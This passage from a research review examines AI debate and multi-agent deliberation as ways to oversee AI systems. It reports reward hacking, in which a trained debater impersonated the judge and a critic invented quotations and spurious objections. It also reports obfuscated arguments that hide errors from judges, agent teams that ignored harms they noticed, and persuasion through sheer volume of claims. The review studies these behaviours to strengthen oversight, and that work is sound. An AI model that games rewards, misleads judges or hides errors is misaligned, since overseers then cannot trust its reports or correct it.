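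A language model could also read the whole debate and decide the outcome. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested whether models rate arguments as QuAD, an earlier version of the same semantics, would. The models matched QuAD only partly, and their ratings depended on the length of the debate and the order of the arguments. In QuAD, order makes no difference once the supports and attacks are known. Calculating the ratings separately would remove that inconsistency, though a model might still misread which arguments support or attack which.

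The clearest benefit of the added rules is therefore that they make debates easier to follow. A formal semantics also makes verdicts consistent with the arguments and their strengths. Neither the PERSUASIO debates nor the comparison with QuAD shows a gain in accuracy. The PERSUASIO debates were about political questions with no correct answer, and the QuAD comparison measured agreement with a semantics, which doesn't establish that a verdict is correct.

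### When nobody has to raise the problem

Agents increasingly work in teams that build things rather than answer questions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether teams of Claude models make the same safety choices as a single agent. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

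The team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

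Srinivasan and colleagues then let the agents talk more. A group chat partly helped the two most capable models on the sepsis task, but it did not help reliably across models and tasks. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

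The main problem seems to have been that no agent was responsible for the whole program. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or left it to others. On the sepsis task, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4 after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker on the news task.

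A duty to answer challenges would not have been enough here, because it applies only after somebody raises a problem. Putting one agent in charge is closer to assigning a burden of production, as Prakken's adjudicator does, except that this agent can also repair the program. The experiment measures how teams weigh safety against cost, using the single agent's choice as the standard. It doesn't test whether discussion makes factual answers more accurate.

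### Accountability dialogues

Agents can also question one another after something has gone wrong. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that software agents should be able to demand and give accounts of their actions. The process has three phases:

1. The agent responsible gives an account of what it did.
2. The questioner asks for more information, and the agent explains or defends its choices.
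3. The questioner reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction or a remedy.

The second phase needs a dialogue protocol. Cranefield and Oren expect it to combine information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion, with "why" questions about past choices and "what if" questions about alternatives. They have not yet specified or tested it.

In their example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake. A human operator asks why it took an indirect route, and it answers that another robot was rescuing casualties on the direct route. An obstacle missing from the map then delayed it further. Asked why it had not requested a new map, the robot cites a rule that allows this only if the current map is at least a day old. Its map was two hours old. The operator reduces the limit to one hour for all the robots.

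To answer such questions, an agent needs not only a commitment store but also a record of the situation, its options and its reasons at the time of each decision. Batra and colleagues' finding makes this record especially important for language models, because a model asked for its reasons later could give a plausible explanation that played no part in the decision. Reasons written down at the time could have the same fault, but the record would at least show what information the model had.

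An accurate account can still lead to a bad remedy. The operator also orders more frequent mapping flights and postpones drone maintenance to make time for them. Several drones stop working a few days later, and a second inquiry finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician.

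## AI debate before a judge

In a judged debate, two language models argue before a judge, usually less capable than they are, who decides which one wins. This differs from multi-agent debate, in which the models settle on an answer among themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't check. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, which fails if an answer has flaws that the raters can't see. A second model could point out these flaws, but it might be wrong or dishonest too, so the first model needs a chance to reply.

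### The proposal

The simplest version works like this:

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, can be copies of one model. They choose their own answers and may agree, although many later experiments assigned debaters opposite sides. After training, users can take the opening answer without running a debate.

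In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. In Dung's frameworks, this reply reinstates Bali. The agents follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about the two places, and an agent that abandons that line ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") loses.

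As in the argument games, a single win proves little if the loser missed a better reply. Irving and colleagues rely on training to make both agents so strong that the winner of a single line of argument is also the side that would win the whole tree of possible arguments.

### How one disputed step can settle a long chain

Suppose the judge is a program *H* that runs in polynomial time. Alone, it can answer only the questions in P. If Alice can give it a statement *x* to check, it can settle questions in NP. If Bob can then reply with *y*, Alice wins on question *q* when

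∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

that is, when she has a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. These are the questions in Σ₂ᵖ, and each further statement adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues show that with polynomially many statements and perfect debaters, a suitable judge of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE.

One example is a debate over how many prime numbers lie in a range. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. In each round, she has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

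| Round | Disputed range and Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | Bob disputes | True count there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0–15: seven | 0–7: four; 8–15: three | 8–15 | Two |
| 2 | 8–15: three | 8–11: one; 12–15: two | 12–15 | One |
| 3 | 12–15: two | 12–13: one; 14–15: one | 14–15 | None |
| 4 | 14–15: one | 14: none; 15: one | 15 | None |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 15 is not prime. If Alice had said six and counted honestly, Bob could not have found a half with a false count. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds.

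The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy. For real debates, they assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider this an empirical question and list several reasons to doubt it. People may believe whatever fits their existing views. Some arguments use concepts that the judge doesn't understand, and others combine many pieces of weak evidence, so no single step settles them.

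### Arguments with an error nobody can find

In the table, Bob always knew which half contained the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported debates between people, many about physics problems, in which the honest debater often didn't know where the error was. A dishonest debater could construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

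Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number. Efficient tests can show that it is not prime without finding its factors, which no publicly known method can find efficiently. Suppose the dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false but not which one. Reliably choosing the right half in every round would amount to factoring the number.

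The dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, though it is hard to say where. The judge then sees a long argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely a mistake is. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be correct if it is dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard. They found no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments. To construct an argument of this kind, a debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, but that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater either is defending something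 true or has accumulated many false assumptions that nobody has identified.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose steps a person can follow, however long the argument. They now think a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that the debaters could find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it would fail only if it had many flaws.

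### Two theoretical replies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for systems that behave partly at random. The original halving method works poorly for these systems because a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the result is extremely unlikely.

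The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a program, they would have to document why every part works instead of concentrating on one disputed function. That rules out the very long arguments that halving was meant to handle.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep the step-by-step approach but give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns them probabilities and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. She earns points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to Bob's error. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

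A simplified example shows why this helps. Alice claims that a number is prime because none of ten ranges contains its smallest factor. One of them does, but neither debater knows which. Bob knows that one of her ten subclaims must be false, so he gives each subclaim a probability of 90% and her conclusion a probability of zero. If Alice says that 90% is too low for some range and the judge checks it, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the factor.

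Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers earn, and needs only moderately more computation than hers.
- Completeness: an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subquestion can secure a positive expected reward whatever Bob does, as long as her argument is stable.

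An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. In the example with ten ranges, *ρ* is 10, since a 10% chance of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion certain to be false. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies is more stable. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, *ρ* is 4.

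An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the depth of the argument. With *ρ* = 10 and *d* = 3, this is only 1/10,000, which would be hard to learn from. A correct argument that depends delicately on every step may therefore lose, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept because it errs on the side of safety. Bob's extra computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects this.

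### Experiments that hide information from the judge

In 2018, no models outperformed people at arguing, so Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate with debaters that knew more than the judge instead of debaters that reasoned better. In their test, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and reached the correct verdict in 88.9% of cases when the debaters chose the six pixels.

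Most of the following experiments used reading-comprehension questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) obtained good results with language models as debaters, and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

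Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In these experiments, the adviser was assigned a wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

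A gullible judge can make consultancy look worse than it is. In his talk on this research, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an AI judge that agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a better-calibrated judge. They also trained debaters by having them argue against themselves. Even with this judge, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

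A newer experiment shows that style can sway human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate between language models about a detective story they hadn't read. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length. They did this equally for debaters who accused the culprit and debaters who accused an innocent suspect. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

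Two features of the design limit this result. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so an opponent could not point out fallacies introduced by the rewriting. The experiment therefore tests only how well the judge resists manipulation when the opponent cannot expose it.

### Experiments in which the debaters are only more capable

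When the judge can't see the story, a debater can help just by quoting the right passage. Results from that setting therefore don't show that debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but isn't capable enough to evaluate it, which is closer to the problem of supervising a superhuman system. An earlier study by Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this case with weak judges and strong debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

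In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution.

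| Debater | Judge | Change in score from adding a critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 or +7.3 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. The critics could agree with the proposer, so the experiment doesn't test a critic that has to attack a correct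 answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who start out with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, each arguing an assigned side. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case.

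| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% (not a significant change) |

People judging debates alone improved significantly, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy would also have risen if the debate had merely made them give up their first opinions and guess. Their final accuracy of 58% is better than guessing but still a poor basis for training.

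The model judges in the table were not given false beliefs beforehand, and their results were mixed. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. For people, voting worked better than further discussion, which left their accuracy almost unchanged. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts in groups of three, copies in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than copies in a wrong minority corrected theirs. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern.

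### Training debaters to win

These experiments mostly tested existing models, but the original proposal is about what models learn when they are rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution, and her reward was the share of the judge's votes in favor of it being correct. In the debate condition, Bob also wrote a critique before the judge voted, and his reward was the remaining share.

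The baseline led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task well. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, she did this in almost every solution, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

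The difference at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the correct answers.

The debates were less impressive. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Late in training, Bob rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy also improved while the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

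Training can thus improve the answers even if one debater's arguments are often dishonest. Such dishonesty is a problem if the aim is an honest system. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer relying on debate to prevent an AI research agent from sabotaging its work would have to establish that the agent has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its occasional errors are tolerable. Bob's behaviour is evidence against assuming that an agent good at debate will be mostly honest.

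### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a listener can resist a persuasive AI without help. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation on a neutral topic, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

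Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

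Nobody argued back in these conversations, and the issues had no correct answer, so they don't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They do show that listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims on their own, so a debate needs an opponent to point them out. The effect of volume also fits Bob's success with long critiques. A human expert debating an AI before a judge would probably need limits on the length and speed of the AI's arguments to have a fair chance.

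### Judged debate as a dialogue game

In Prakken's terms, a judged debate is conflict resolution, because a debater can lose without conceding. But the judge usually does much less than the adjudicator in his model. It reads the transcript and gives a verdict, without excluding moves or assigning burdens of proof, and it has no *in* and *out* labels to show which objections remain unanswered. If the verdict is wrong, training rewards the wrong debater.

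Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits includes a test of a commitment rule. In one version, the dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance. In the other, it won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Correct verdicts without commitment | With commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Some of the improvement may come from the commitment leaving the judge with two digits to compare instead of ten. In every debate, Carro and colleagues also required their debaters to stick to a coherent line of argument, so their results don't show whether the requirement helped.

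Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters made vague statements and later claimed whatever meaning suited them. A commitment store would not have solved this problem, because it records only the words. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the debater's later arguments. If its answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the opponent can show this to the judge. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. They adopted it because of what they saw in their trial debates, which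 is weaker evidence than a comparison of debates with and without it.

Letting the judge ask questions may not help, because the judge may not know what to ask. In preliminary experiments by Elasky and colleagues, allowing questions had no significant effect on accuracy.

A duty to answer could stop a debater from avoiding awkward points, but it could also help a debater that makes many claims at once. Irving and colleagues therefore don't require a debater to answer everything, and refuting one of the opponent's claims is enough to win. Barnes and Christiano deal with evasion by having debaters object to particular claims, then making one claim and its objection the subject of the next round. To stop a debater from asking the same question forever, they make it give up part of its score to continue a line of argument. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a format in which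 a specially trained judge evaluates the whole transcript instead of one crucial point. This format is less brittle, but some questions take a great deal of effort to settle.

The experiments provide more evidence about the opportunity to reply than about a duty to reply. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice answer Bob's critique helped only when they weakened the judge.

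Prover-estimator debate shifts the burden of proof to Alice, the prover, who has to show that the doubts of Bob, the estimator, are misplaced. Bob no longer has to locate the error, but he can lose points for unreasonable doubts, unlike a player who keeps asking "why?" in a persuasion game. This rule is supported by a proof that it works under the stated assumptions, not by an experiment with language models.

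The burden of persuasion, which decides who loses when the evidence is balanced, would be easier to test. Researchers could tell some judges to reject an answer unless its defender has made the better case, and others to accept it unless the critic has, then compare their errors. According to Elasky and colleagues, the first instruction might be better for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. But with a critic as aggressive as Kenton and colleagues' Bob, a judge given that instruction might reject almost everything.
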